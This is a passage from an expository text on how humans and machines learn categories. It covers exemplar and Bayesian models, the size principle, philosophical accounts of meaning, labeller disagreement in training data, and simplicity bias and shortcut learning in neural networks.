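The card 1110 is closer than 1010 to the prototype of A, 1111, so any theory that adds up evidence from separate features predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn. The exemplar model predicts that 1010 will be easier, because it differs by one feature from two other A cards and no B cards, while 1110 differs by one feature from one other A card and two B cards. If each difference multiplies similarity by 0.3, the model predicts 85 percent correct for 1010 and 71 percent for 1110. People made fewer errors on 1010.

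Some of the evidence is weaker. Only 19 of the 32 people got through the nine cards without an error within the sixteen rounds allowed. In a later test, people again did better on 1010, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The model also helps explain why people forget the examples they studied faster than they lose the ability to sort new ones. In another of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, people tested again after a week kept about 41 percent of their above-chance score on old cards, and 64 percent on the three new cards that they had at first sorted clearly better than chance. Prototype theorists attributed such results to memories of single cases fading before the summary does. In the exemplar model, which has no summary, forgetting makes the remembered cards harder to tell apart. This lowers scores most on old cards because each had a perfect match in memory to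 begin with.

### Attention

Medin and Schaffer assumed that differences on a feature matter more when people attend to it. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky later built this into the formula by having a difference on feature *k* multiply similarity by e^(−*c w*ₖ), where *w*ₖ is the share of attention that the feature receives. The shares add up to 1, and *c* sets how sharply the person tells items apart.

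The model reproduces the human order of difficulty for the six types only when attention can shift between features. Suppose a person has seen all eight cards and spreads attention evenly, with each difference again multiplying similarity by 0.3. The model's accuracy is then 77 percent for type I, 72 for IV, 71 for III, 66 for V, 64 for II and 58 for VI. Type II comes fifth, although people find it the second easiest. Dividing all her attention between colour and shape raises her accuracy on type II to 76 percent, because the number of figures doesn't matter there. Attending only to colour raises her accuracy on type I to 97 percent. She gains little or nothing from shifting attention on types III, IV and V, because all three features matter.

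So if people could not attend to the features separately, type II should lose its advantage. Later experiments used features that people tend to perceive as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, and type II became harder than types III, IV and V. Boolean complexity does not predict this, because the formulas are the same however the features look. The result is good evidence that similarity and attention matter even in categories that have a clear rule.

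### Rules with exceptions

In his review *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman criticizes most current theories for assuming that learners store exemplars and avoid summarizing them. A compromise is that people learn a simple rule and remember its exceptions. Feldman mentions several models of this sort, and Nosofsky himself helped develop one.

Such a model does well on Medin and Schaffer's nine cards. The rule "A if the first digit is 1" sorts seven of them correctly, and its exceptions are 0111 and 1100. The rule "A if the third digit is 1" also sorts seven correctly, and its exceptions are 1101 and 0110. People made the most errors on these four exceptions and on 1110. That card obeys both rules, but it differs by only one digit from each of the two exceptions in category B, so someone who remembered one of those exceptions imperfectly could easily mistake 1110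 for it.

The average errors therefore do not show whether people stored all nine cards or learned a rule and two exceptions. If some people used the first digit and others the third, their average errors could look like those of people who used no rule. The choice of rule matters for new cards, because someone using the first digit would put the unseen card 1000 in category A, and someone using the third would put it in B.

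### The number game

Explanations based on rule length or similarity to remembered cases leave out how the examples were chosen. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. He told eight people that a computer program accepted some of the numbers up to 100. He showed them one or more accepted numbers, described as random examples, and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

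After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87, so they were using both arithmetic and closeness to 16. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave high ratings to numbers near these four, and the ratings fell with distance, dropping below one half about two or three away.

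The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two", but four even numbers drawn at random would be unlikely to all be powers of two. Bayes' rule takes this into account by multiplying each rule's *prior* probability (how plausible it was before any examples) by its *likelihood* (the probability of getting these examples if the rule is true). Scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the *posterior* probabilities, which are how plausible each rule is after the examples.

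If someone draws examples at random from the category, a rule that covers *m* numbers gives each example it covers a probability of 1/*m*. For *n* independent draws that all fit the rule, the likelihood is (1/*m*)^*n*. Each new example therefore adds credibility to smaller categories that contain all the examples, relative to larger ones, which is called the *size principle*. For example, there are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so examples that fit both rules are more likely under the powers-of-two rule.

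| Examples | Likelihood, even numbers | Likelihood, powers of two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/50 | 1/6 | 8.3 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/6,250,000 | 1/1,296 | about 4,800 |

Suppose the learner initially thought "even numbers" was ten times as likely as "powers of two". After seeing 16, she still slightly prefers "even numbers", by 1.2 to 1. After all four examples, she prefers "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

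Now suppose someone picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and then says whether each belongs. The chance of picking 16 is 1/100 whichever rule is true, and both rules give it the label "yes". The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1 after any number of powers of two, and the learner who preferred "even numbers" by ten to one should still do so.

### Why size is not enough

A learner that used only the size principle would be far too cautious. Given the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" has about five times the likelihood of "powers of two", because it covers only those four numbers. A list of the examples always has the highest likelihood. People don't choose such a list, so they must consider it implausible from the start. The prior captures a preference for simple or natural rules, and the number game provides direct evidence for it, which Feldman's experiment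 could not.

Tenenbaum's model also adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include a new number to find how likely it is to belong, rather than picking a single rule. This explains why people seem to follow a rule in some cases and go by similarity in others. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one rule has nearly all the probability, so the answers are close to yes or no. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, many ranges of numbers fit almost equally well. "From 16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "from 15 to 24" covers ten, so four examples favour the smaller range by a factor of only 2.4. The probability is spread over many overlapping ranges, most of which include 17 and few of which include 40.

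The model's predictions explained 91 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. A version without the size principle explained 74 percent, because its predictions did not become more definite as examples accumulated. A version that kept the size principle but used only the smallest fitting rule, instead of averaging over rules, explained 47 percent.

### Examples from a teacher

The two ways of picking examples in the number game are called *strong sampling*, in which someone draws them from the category, and *weak sampling*, in which someone picks items regardless of the category and then labels them. The careless experimenter's 45 cards show how much the difference can matter. All nine of her positive cards had three green figures. The deck has 27 green cards, and nine different ones drawn at random would all have three figures only about once in 4.7 million times. A learner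 who assumes strong sampling will therefore be almost certain that the rule is "green and three figures", but, like the wholist, she would be right only by luck.

In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people learning a word consider how its examples were chosen. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) describes the experiment. People saw unfamiliar objects that fell into broad kinds and narrower ones, as dogs include Dalmatians. They learned a new word from three objects of one narrow kind. For some people, a teacher who knew the word pointed out all three. Others saw one object and picked the other two themselves, and the experimenter told them they were right. Both groups had the same three examples, but only the teacher knew which objects the word covered and could choose examples from among them. As the size principle predicts, people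 with a teacher more often took the word to mean the narrow kind.

The effect was very large. Cohen's *d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations, was 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children (0.5 counts as medium). But the studies included only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times, recruiting 1,185 people in total. All five effects were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Pooling these results with the original studies gave a *d* of 0.53. The effect is probably real and about a third as large as the first adult study suggested.

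Lewis and Frank had to exclude people who picked objects of another kind when choosing for themselves, 63 in the largest study. The remaining people who chose for themselves may already have leaned towards the narrow meaning, which would make the measured difference too small.

Infants seem to reason in a similar way. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) found that infants generalised differently depending on how someone had drawn the sample.

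A good teacher does more than draw examples at random, however. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who picks examples according to how strongly they would lead a learner to the right rule, and a learner who knows this:

*P*(teacher shows *d* | rule *h*) ∝ *P*(learner infers *h* | *d*)^*α*

*P*(learner infers *h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(teacher shows *d* | rule *h*) × *P*(*h*)

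Here *d* is the set of examples, and *α* sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful ones. Each line depends on the other, so the model starts with random examples and recalculates both lines until the results stop changing.

Shafto and colleagues tested it with 73 students in a game about a hidden rectangle. The model predicts that a helpful teacher who shows two points inside the rectangle will choose opposite corners, and that the learner will expect this. Students who believed a teacher had picked the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The comparison is less clean than Xu and Tenenbaum's because the two groups saw different points. But students who played the teacher also strongly preferred corners, so teachers and learners seem to share the expectation.

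### Can a prior explain anything?

Critics of Bayesian models object that a theorist who is free to choose the prior can fit whatever people do. This is true for a single set of examples. The theorist can get any desired posterior by dividing each rule's desired probability by its likelihood, scaling the results to sum to 1, and using them as the prior. Suppose a person who has seen 16 finds "even numbers" and "powers of two" equally likely. A theorist can say either that she assumes weak sampling and had no prior preference between the rules, or that she assumes strong sampling and had preferred "even numbers" by 8.3 to 1.

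The two explanations make different predictions when she sees 8, 2 and 64. Under strong sampling, these three examples multiply the odds in favour of "powers of two" by about 580, but under weak sampling they don't change the odds. A prior that stays the same throughout can't alter either figure. The sharp change in Tenenbaum's data between one example and four therefore supports the size principle.

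It is less clear how strongly the 91 percent figure supports the model. Tenenbaum adjusted only two numbers in the prior, but he also chose which 5,083 rules to include, 5,050 of them ranges of consecutive numbers. He also had data from only eight people. In a related experiment on learning words, the model explained 98 percent of the variation, but he had built its list of possible meanings from people's own judgments of similarity. The stronger evidence is that versions of the model without the size principle or without averaging did worse in both experiments.

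*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) estimates the prior from people's judgments, in a model that covers concepts about numbers and sets. Such a prior describes what people find plausible but doesn't explain why. It tests the theory only when it predicts judgments that weren't used to estimate it.

Some of the evidence also has other explanations. Xu and Tenenbaum found that people take a new word more narrowly after three very similar examples than after one, as the size principle predicts. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that ordinary memory could produce the same result, since how broadly people generalise has long been known to depend on how varied the examples are and whether they appear together. When they showed the three examples one after another, the effect did not hold. Other critics have noted cases where people learned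 the rule that stood out most instead of the most specific one, which is similar to the salience that Trabasso and Bower measured.

The comparison between teacher and learner avoids most of these objections. Everyone has three examples of the same narrow kind, so neither their number nor their variety can explain the difference. The prior can't explain it either, because the two groups have no reason to differ in what they found plausible beforehand. However, Lewis and Frank note that the theory did not predict how large the effect should be. They also cite work showing that people vary widely in how strongly they assume that examples come from the category. Two people with the same prior can therefore see the same examples and settle on different rules.

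## Public standards and personal criteria

We can call a learner's criterion wrong only if we have a standard to compare it with. In the card experiments, that standard was the experimenter's rule, and researchers measured success by how quickly learners found it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). No experimenter chose a rule for the word "zebra", so the standard for everyday words has to come from somewhere else.

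### Defining and criterial attributes

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin distinguished the public standard for a category from the criteria a learner uses. A *defining attribute* is a feature in the accepted public definition of a category. A *criterial attribute* is a feature that a particular person uses to categorize things, whether or not it is in the public definition. A feature is criterial for a person if changing it changes how likely she is to put a thing in the category. Learning a category then means finding its defining attributes and adopting them as criteria.

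Suppose that Ann calls an animal a zebra if its parents were zebras, and Ben calls it a zebra if it looks like a striped horse. Every animal they have seen with zebra parents looked like a striped horse, and no other animal did, so they have always agreed. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, describes an offspring of two zebras that looks and behaves just like a brown horse because of an experimental diet. Ann should say that this animal is a zebra, and Ben should say that it isn't.

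When Hampton put this case to people in an earlier study, only a third agreed that the animal was really a zebra. A third also said "orange" when he described an orange tree's fruit that had grown, under special conditions, to look and taste like a lemon. Most people sided with Ben, although Hampton points out that some may have thought a diet could change what kind of animal it was. Someone who thought so might share Ann's view that an animal's inner nature matters and still give Ben's answer, so a diagnostic case that shows two people differ may not show exactly how.

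Bruner's distinction also requires a public definition to exist. *The Classical View*, a textbook chapter on the theory that concepts have definitions, describes Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no set of features defines the word "game". Solitaire has no teams, ring-around-a-rosy has no winner, and whistling can be amusing without being a game. The chapter replies that nobody has found the definition yet. This is a fair point, but it gives little help to learners who need a definition now.

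Some things belong to different categories under technical and common definitions. A tomato meets a technical definition of fruit because it has seeds, and a common definition of vegetable because of its role in meals. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide which definition applied to an import tax, and it chose the common one. Someone who calls tomatoes fruit is using a defining attribute, but not the one that determined the tax.

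### How much people differ

In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), thirty Princeton students judged whether items belonged to categories, using 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit", and judged the same pairs again weeks later. They agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about typical members (a chair as furniture) and unrelated things (a cucumber as furniture). They disagreed with one another about borderline items, such as bookends as furniture, and changed their own answers about these up to 22 percent of the time, according to Noba's online textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*.

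People agree with themselves about categories more than they agree with one another, which suggests that they don't just waver over the blurred edge of a shared concept. Hampton and Passanisi (2015), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, cite work in which one person's ratings of how typical items were of a category correlated at around 0.8 with that person's later ratings, but at only 0.3 to 0.6 with someone else's. They also describe a 2013 analysis by Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms that found two groups of people who drew the category "sport" differently. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80 percent of the time and hiking only 40 percent. The other group showed the reverse pattern.

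Asking people may not reveal whether the first group thinks of sport as skill and the second thinks of it as exercise. Hampton and Passanisi had people rate how typical various items were of a category and how important various features were to it. If people's stated criteria guide their judgments, two people who weigh the features similarly should also rate the items similarly. Both sets of ratings showed stable differences between people, but across five samples, similarity in feature ratings did not predict similarity in item ratings. Clement's and Hislop's participants could not always state the rule they sorted by, and people who have used a word all their lives seem to have the same difficulty.

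In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different concepts people hold for the same word. They recruited 1,799 people and asked half about ten animals and half about ten US politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The 36 questions covered every pair of the other nine animals. People answered each question twice and gave the same answer both times on 88 percent of the questions.

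A statistical model then sorted the people into groups. It preferred few groups, but split people up when their answers differed by more than the inconsistency of a single person would explain. With up to a hundred people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. Its basic form is

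total ≈ *S* + [(*n* − 1) / *n*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. Many groups of one suggest that more remain unseen. If 90 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the formula adds about four, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction, and conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

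In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the results gave similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

The finding that people differ in stable ways seems secure. The count is much less secure, because the model assumes that everyone belongs to a distinct group. If people varied gradually, as they do in height, the model would still divide them into groups. The paper also reports that agreement between people averaged 50 percent, which it interprets to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But its figures for single words are as low as 33 percent. When a large group chooses between two answers, random pairs must agree at least about half the time, so these figures can't be simple rates of agreement.

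More importantly, people can judge similarity differently and still agree on membership. Two people may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale but always agree on which animals are penguins. Hardly anyone uses grace to decide whether something is a seal. The study therefore shows that people associate different things with a word, but not how often they would apply the word differently.

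Its result about how much agreement people expect from others doesn't depend on the count. After each answer, people guessed how many out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two-thirds whether the true figure was near zero or near 80 percent, and guessed higher only when agreement was almost universal. Most people whose answer almost nobody shared still believed they were in the majority.

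*Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) used cartoon faces to test whether people differ only over borderline cases. First, 253 people made the faces as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, each using a slider to change one feature before passing the face on. Then 684 others rated how well words such as "happy" and "sad" fitted the faces. When the ratings were combined into positive and negative feeling, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But their ratings for "happy" alone varied more over the happy faces than over the ambiguous ones. This doesn't contradict McCloskey and Glucksberg, whose students had to answer yes or no, because people can agree that a face is happy and still disagree about how happy it is.

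### Plus and quus

If people differ this much, perhaps the standard is whatever most of them do. The best-known argument for looking to the community is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It starts with arithmetic, where one would expect no doubt about the correct answer.

Imagine someone who has added many numbers, but never one as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic says that, to be faithful to what she has always meant by "plus", she should answer 5. Perhaps she always meant *quus*:

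*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both rules. The grue problem has the same structure, but Goodman asked what her evidence supports, while Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant one rule rather than the other. She can't appeal to a rule she learned, such as counting two heaps together, because the sceptic will ask what she meant by "counting". She also can't appeal to the fact that she was always disposed to say 125. Her dispositions cover only numbers she could live long enough to add, and they include mistakes. If her dispositions determined what she meant, a tendency to forget to carry the one would be part of what she means by "plus", and she could never be wrong.

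Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, answers that no fact about her alone makes it true that she means addition. On this view, her answers can be correct or incorrect only where other people can check them. Others say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying so if she starts answering 5.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian objected in 1989 that a whole community can make the same mistake. If one person takes a cow for a horse on a dark night, everybody else may do so too. If agreement made an answer correct, "horse" would then be the correct answer. Defenders of Kripke reply that he never equates correctness with agreement and only describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. This reply avoids the absurd result but does not explain what makes the common answer right. The community has also done only finitely many sums,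 so the sceptic can ask whether the community itself means plus or quus.

On Kripke's account, passing every test so far doesn't show that a learner has the rule for addition in her head, because nothing could show that. She still counts as having the concept, on the same terms as everyone else, until she gives an answer the others can't accept. Likewise, the experimenter's intention to teach "green" doesn't by itself settle how every future card should be classified, since the sceptic can ask what the experimenter meant by "green".

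### Experts and corrections

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) gives most speakers a smaller part in fixing the standard. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people know the difference and he was ready to rely on them. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*. Many people wear gold and talk about it, but only a few can test whether something is gold. The others use the word with the meaning that those few help to maintain.

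On this account, a learner can pass every ordinary test and still have the wrong criterion. Someone who identifies gold by its colour and shine will usually be right but will mistake a good imitation for gold, and their criterion was wrong even before they saw the imitation. Putnam went further and held that people in 1750 already used "water" for H₂O, although no one could have tested for it then. So there may be a standard that nobody can yet apply, and everyone who labels the examples could be wrong.

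How far ordinary speakers accept such a standard seems to depend on the word. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, Hampton found that people generally accepted an item as a category member more often the more typical they thought it. Bats were an exception. People rated them moderately typical of birds but hardly ever called them birds, apparently because they followed biologists rather than appearances. But Hampton also describes research by Barbara Malt showing that people decide what counts as water by where a liquid came from and what it is used for, as well as by its chemical composition. The horse-like zebra suggests that even with biological words, people may go by either biology or appearance. Putnam's account works best where people agree on who the experts are. A botanist, for example, has no obvious authority over what a cook calls a vegetable.

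Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) describes a man who slightly misunderstands the word "arthritis." He has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for instance that he has it in his wrists and ankles. When he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, the doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

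Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There, what he says about his thigh may be true. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases, so Burge concludes that what the man believes depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

One could object that the man had his own concept, call it "tharthritis", which covers thighs, and was mistaken only about which word other people use for it. This objection belongs to the internalist approach common in psychology, which Hampton (1999), in *Conceptions of concepts*, contrasts with an externalist one. Burge's best reply is that the man himself thinks he was wrong about arthritis, not that he was right about something else.

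Burge's account makes a learner's response to correction matter as much as her record on tests. Someone who has passed every test with a slightly wrong criterion may still have the public concept if she treats the public standard as the one she was trying to meet, though she hasn't fully mastered it. A trained classifier with fixed weights that labels a pain in the thigh as arthritis will still do so after a doctor says this is wrong. Further training can change its answer, but it's unclear whether that amounts to accepting a correction. The question hardly matters on the objector's view, because whatever rule the learner follows is its concept. On this view, passing the tests shows only that the learner's concept and the public one have matched on the cases tested so far.

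### When the labellers disagree

Training data for machines often come from many people, who may each apply a different criterion, so the labels may not reflect a single "intended concept". The usual remedy is to take the majority answer for each item, but the resulting labels may follow a rule that no labeller used.

Suppose three people each learn the made-up word "dax" from a single example, one green square. One takes it to mean "green", another "square" and the third "one figure". They then label the eight cards that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's six types divide into categories.

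| Card | "green" | "square" | "one figure" | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One green square | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two green squares | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One green circle | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Two green circles | yes | no | no | no |
| One red square | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two red squares | no | yes | no | no |
| One red circle | no | no | yes | no |
| Two red circles | no | no | no | no |

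The majority column follows the rule "at least two of the features green, square and one figure", which is type IV. A learner that masters this rule scores eight out of eight on the majority labels but agrees with each labeller on only six cards. If the intended concept is a rule that somebody meant to teach, the learner has not learned it, despite its perfect score.

Two learners can each score six out of eight even though one has a concept that a competent person also has and the other contradicts all three labellers on the only two cards where they agree. The first learner sorts by "green", so it agrees with one labeller on every card and with each of the others on four. The second gives the majority answer on the six disputed cards, but it rejects the card with one green square, which all three labellers accept, and accepts the card with two red circles, which all three reject. It agrees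 with each labeller on four cards.

To tell such learners apart, researchers have to keep each person's labels and compare each learner with each person across many items. Even if at least one labeller agrees with a learner on every item, the learner may match nobody's criterion, because it could agree with different labellers on different items. When few items are disputed, a learner may also match someone by chance. Six yes-or-no items allow 64 patterns of answers, so if 32 labellers gave 32 different patterns, a learner that guessed at random would match one of them half the time.

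Real labels show divisions of this kind. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected about fifty ratings of how likely one sentence was to be true given another, for each of several hundred sentence pairs. For about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters described the ratings better than one. Averaging those ratings would have produced a middling answer that few people had given. The disagreements persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gathered more ratings and when they varied how much context people saw.

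Some researchers now treat the spread of people's answers as part of what a system should learn. The 2025 edition of *Learning with Disagreements*, a competition for language-processing systems, scored entries on how well they predicted both the distribution of labels in the group and the labels given by individual people. A system could predict the distribution well without having learned anyone's criterion, so its predictions for individuals are better evidence of whether it has learned one. Jingwei Ni and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (2025) that language models had trouble predicting how much people would disagree, and that scoring the models against majority labels can hide this.

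Disagreement can also come from carelessness, or from one person's wavering over a borderline case. McCloskey and Glucksberg, and also Marti and colleagues, asked people the same question twice, which helps distinguish wavering from a settled difference, but most datasets record each person's answer only once. Labellers also can't reliably flag disputed items if, like the people who judged finches, they assume most others would agree with them.

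Whether a learner is right to agree with the majority or a minority of labellers depends on what the labels are for. Someone building a filter for offensive comments may want the judgment of the people the comments target, even if they are few among the labellers. For zebras, biologists are the obvious people to ask. If Hampton's participants had labelled his brown, horse-like animal for a training set, the majority label would have been "not a zebra". A learner that went by parentage would have called it a zebra and been marked wrong, even though a third of the labellers and, very probably, the biologists would have agreed with it.

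## Which rule a neural network settles on

When several rules fit the training examples, the one a network learns depends on where its weights start and what changes them during training. This is because the usual training method, *gradient descent*, makes one small change after another to reduce error, without listing the rules that fit and comparing them.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose each training item has two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Items in the category have *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 5, and all others have *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = −5. A linear classifier gives each item the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and puts the item in the category if the score is positive. Any weights for which *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ is positive classify every training item correctly, so the classifier could use *x*₁ alone, *x*₂ alone or a mixture.

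If both weights start at zero, then after any amount of training they are *c* and 5*c* for some positive number *c*. Gradient descent raises the score of an item in the category by adding to each weight in proportion to its measurement, so *w*₂ gains five times as much as *w*₁. It lowers the score of an item outside the category by subtracting a multiple of −1 from *w*₁ and the same multiple of −5 from *w*₂, which again adds to the weights in the ratio 1:5.

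The item (1, −5) shows which measurement the classifier follows, because the two measurements imply different answers. Its score is *c* − 25*c* = −24*c*, so the classifier outputs "no", following *x*₂. Both measurements predicted the training labels perfectly, and *x*₂ determined the answer here only because its values were larger. If *x*₂ were a length in millimetres, recording it in centimetres would have made its values ±0.5. The weights would then have been *c* and 0.5*c*, and the same item would have scored *c* − 0.25*c* = 0.75*c*, so the classifier would have followed *x*₁.

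The starting weights can have the same effect. Every training step changes the two weights in the ratio 1:5, so if two classifiers' starting weights differ in any other ratio, training never makes them the same. The table compares two classifiers, each trained until it gives every correct label a probability of at least 99 percent.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Score for (1, 5) | Score for (1, −5) |
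|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.18 and 0.88 | 4.6 | −4.2 |
| 3 and −0.5 | 3.16 and 0.29 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The two classifiers give the same answers with the same confidence on every training item but opposite answers on the diagnostic case. Much longer training would eventually make the second classifier rely on *x*₂, but its training error is already so small that a programmer would have little reason to continue.

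Suppose a linear classifier is trained on the careless experimenter's 45 cards, with one input for each attribute value, a constant term, and all weights starting at zero. "Green" and "three figures" appear on exactly the same cards, so they get equal weights. A card with only one of the two features therefore scores exactly halfway between the "yes" cards and the "no" cards. After long training on the nine "yes" cards and 36 "no" cards, the classifier gives such a card about a 36 percent chance of belonging to the category. It has settled on "green and three figures", which is the correct rule. But if the experimenter shows each "yes" card four times as often, the chance rises to about 53 percent and the rule becomes "green or three figures", even though the repeated cards carry no new information about the category.

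### A bias towards simple functions

A deep network has many more weights and can compute almost any rule, so its bias is harder to work out by hand. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this bias in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They drew weights at random, without any training, and recorded which rule each set of weights produced. Their network answered yes or no to each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38.

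If all of these were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different rules. Instead, some rules came up again and again, and the common ones were simple. On the curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to the frequencies, about one random network in 90 computes the most common rule. They compared the frequencies with a bound from information theory:

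*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *P*(*f*) is the chance that random weights produce the rule *f*, and *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, based on how far its string of 128 answers can be compressed. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network's layout but not on the rule. If *a* is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of 1,024.

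The bound comes from describing a rule by specifying the network and then giving the rule's place in a list ordered from most to least common. A common rule's place takes few bits to state, so if the network also has a short description, the rule can't be very complex. The argument also requires that many settings of the weights produce the same rule. The bound is only an upper limit on how common a rule can be, so complex rules can't be common, but a particular simple rule may still be rare. The evidence that networks have a strong bias toward simple rules comes from the experiments.

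Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent reaches each rule that fits the examples about as often as drawing weights at random would. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* cites later evidence that this is roughly true for many datasets and types of network. The earlier work had also shown that networks are biased towards simplicity and that they generalise well, but not that the first causes the second. The paper addresses this gap by varying the bias, which larger random starting weights weaken in one type of network.

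Networks were trained on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any 64 labels, and a learner that picked one of these rules at random did no better than chance on the test. When the true rule was simple, networks with the usual strong bias toward simple rules did well, and networks with a weaker bias did much worse. Both did badly when the true rule was very complex.

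A modest weakening of the bias toward simple rules matters so much because the number of rules with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each has a probability of about 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If each has a probability of 2^(−0.8*K*) instead, the total probability of rules with complexity *K* grows as 2^(0.2*K*), and rules of complexity 100 together are about a million times as likely as the simplest. In the experiment, even the network with the weak bias gave the simplest rules about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex rules.

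This is good evidence that a simplicity bias helps explain why networks generalise, but networks with this bias may not learn the intended concept. In the same experiment, the networks with the strong bias most often learned a rule simpler than the true one.

### A simple feature can hide a harder one

*Shortcuts* often arise in this way. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on the training data through a feature that isn't part of the intended concept. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for almost every picture and needs only a simple boundary, but it fails on polar bears. Shape would work for nearly all the pictures but is harder to learn.

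One experiment tested which kind of feature networks use by training them on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs, then replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance with random digits, but their outputs hardly changed with random vehicles. Yet one of the networks could reach 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

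Shah and colleagues also tested artificial features, measuring difficulty by the number of cut-off points needed to separate the categories. A simple feature needs one, such as zero. A harder one needs four, because its values fall into five bands that alternate between the categories. When one simple feature and 249 harder ones each predicted the label perfectly, the network relied entirely on the simple one. Clement's participants also often ended up using only one of two cues, but some of them learned the second along the way.

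A network can rely on the simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. In another test, the simple feature was right 95 percent of the time, while several features that needed six cut-off points were always right. Six networks of different sizes scored about 95 percent on new items, but only at chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. The networks had scored at least 98 percent on the training items, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions to the simple feature individually, without learning the features that would have covered all of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the harder ones and scored 100 percent.

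Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to bring out the effect, and they only conjecture that it explains failures on natural images. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposes a mechanism in which training amplifies simple features that carry a lot of information about the label. If these features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, the network in effect loses the other features that its random starting weights gave it. The paper's tests on real images are consistent with this mechanism but do not establish it.

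More training data can lead a network to choose the intended rule over a shortcut, depending on how well the shortcut predicts the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys all the labels. The message contains a rule and corrections for the rule's mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and is right 90 percent of the time, while the intended rule takes 200 bits and is right 99 percent of the time. Corrections take about 0.47 bits per label for the shortcut and 0.08 for the intended rule, so the intended rule gives the shorter message once there are more than about 460 examples.

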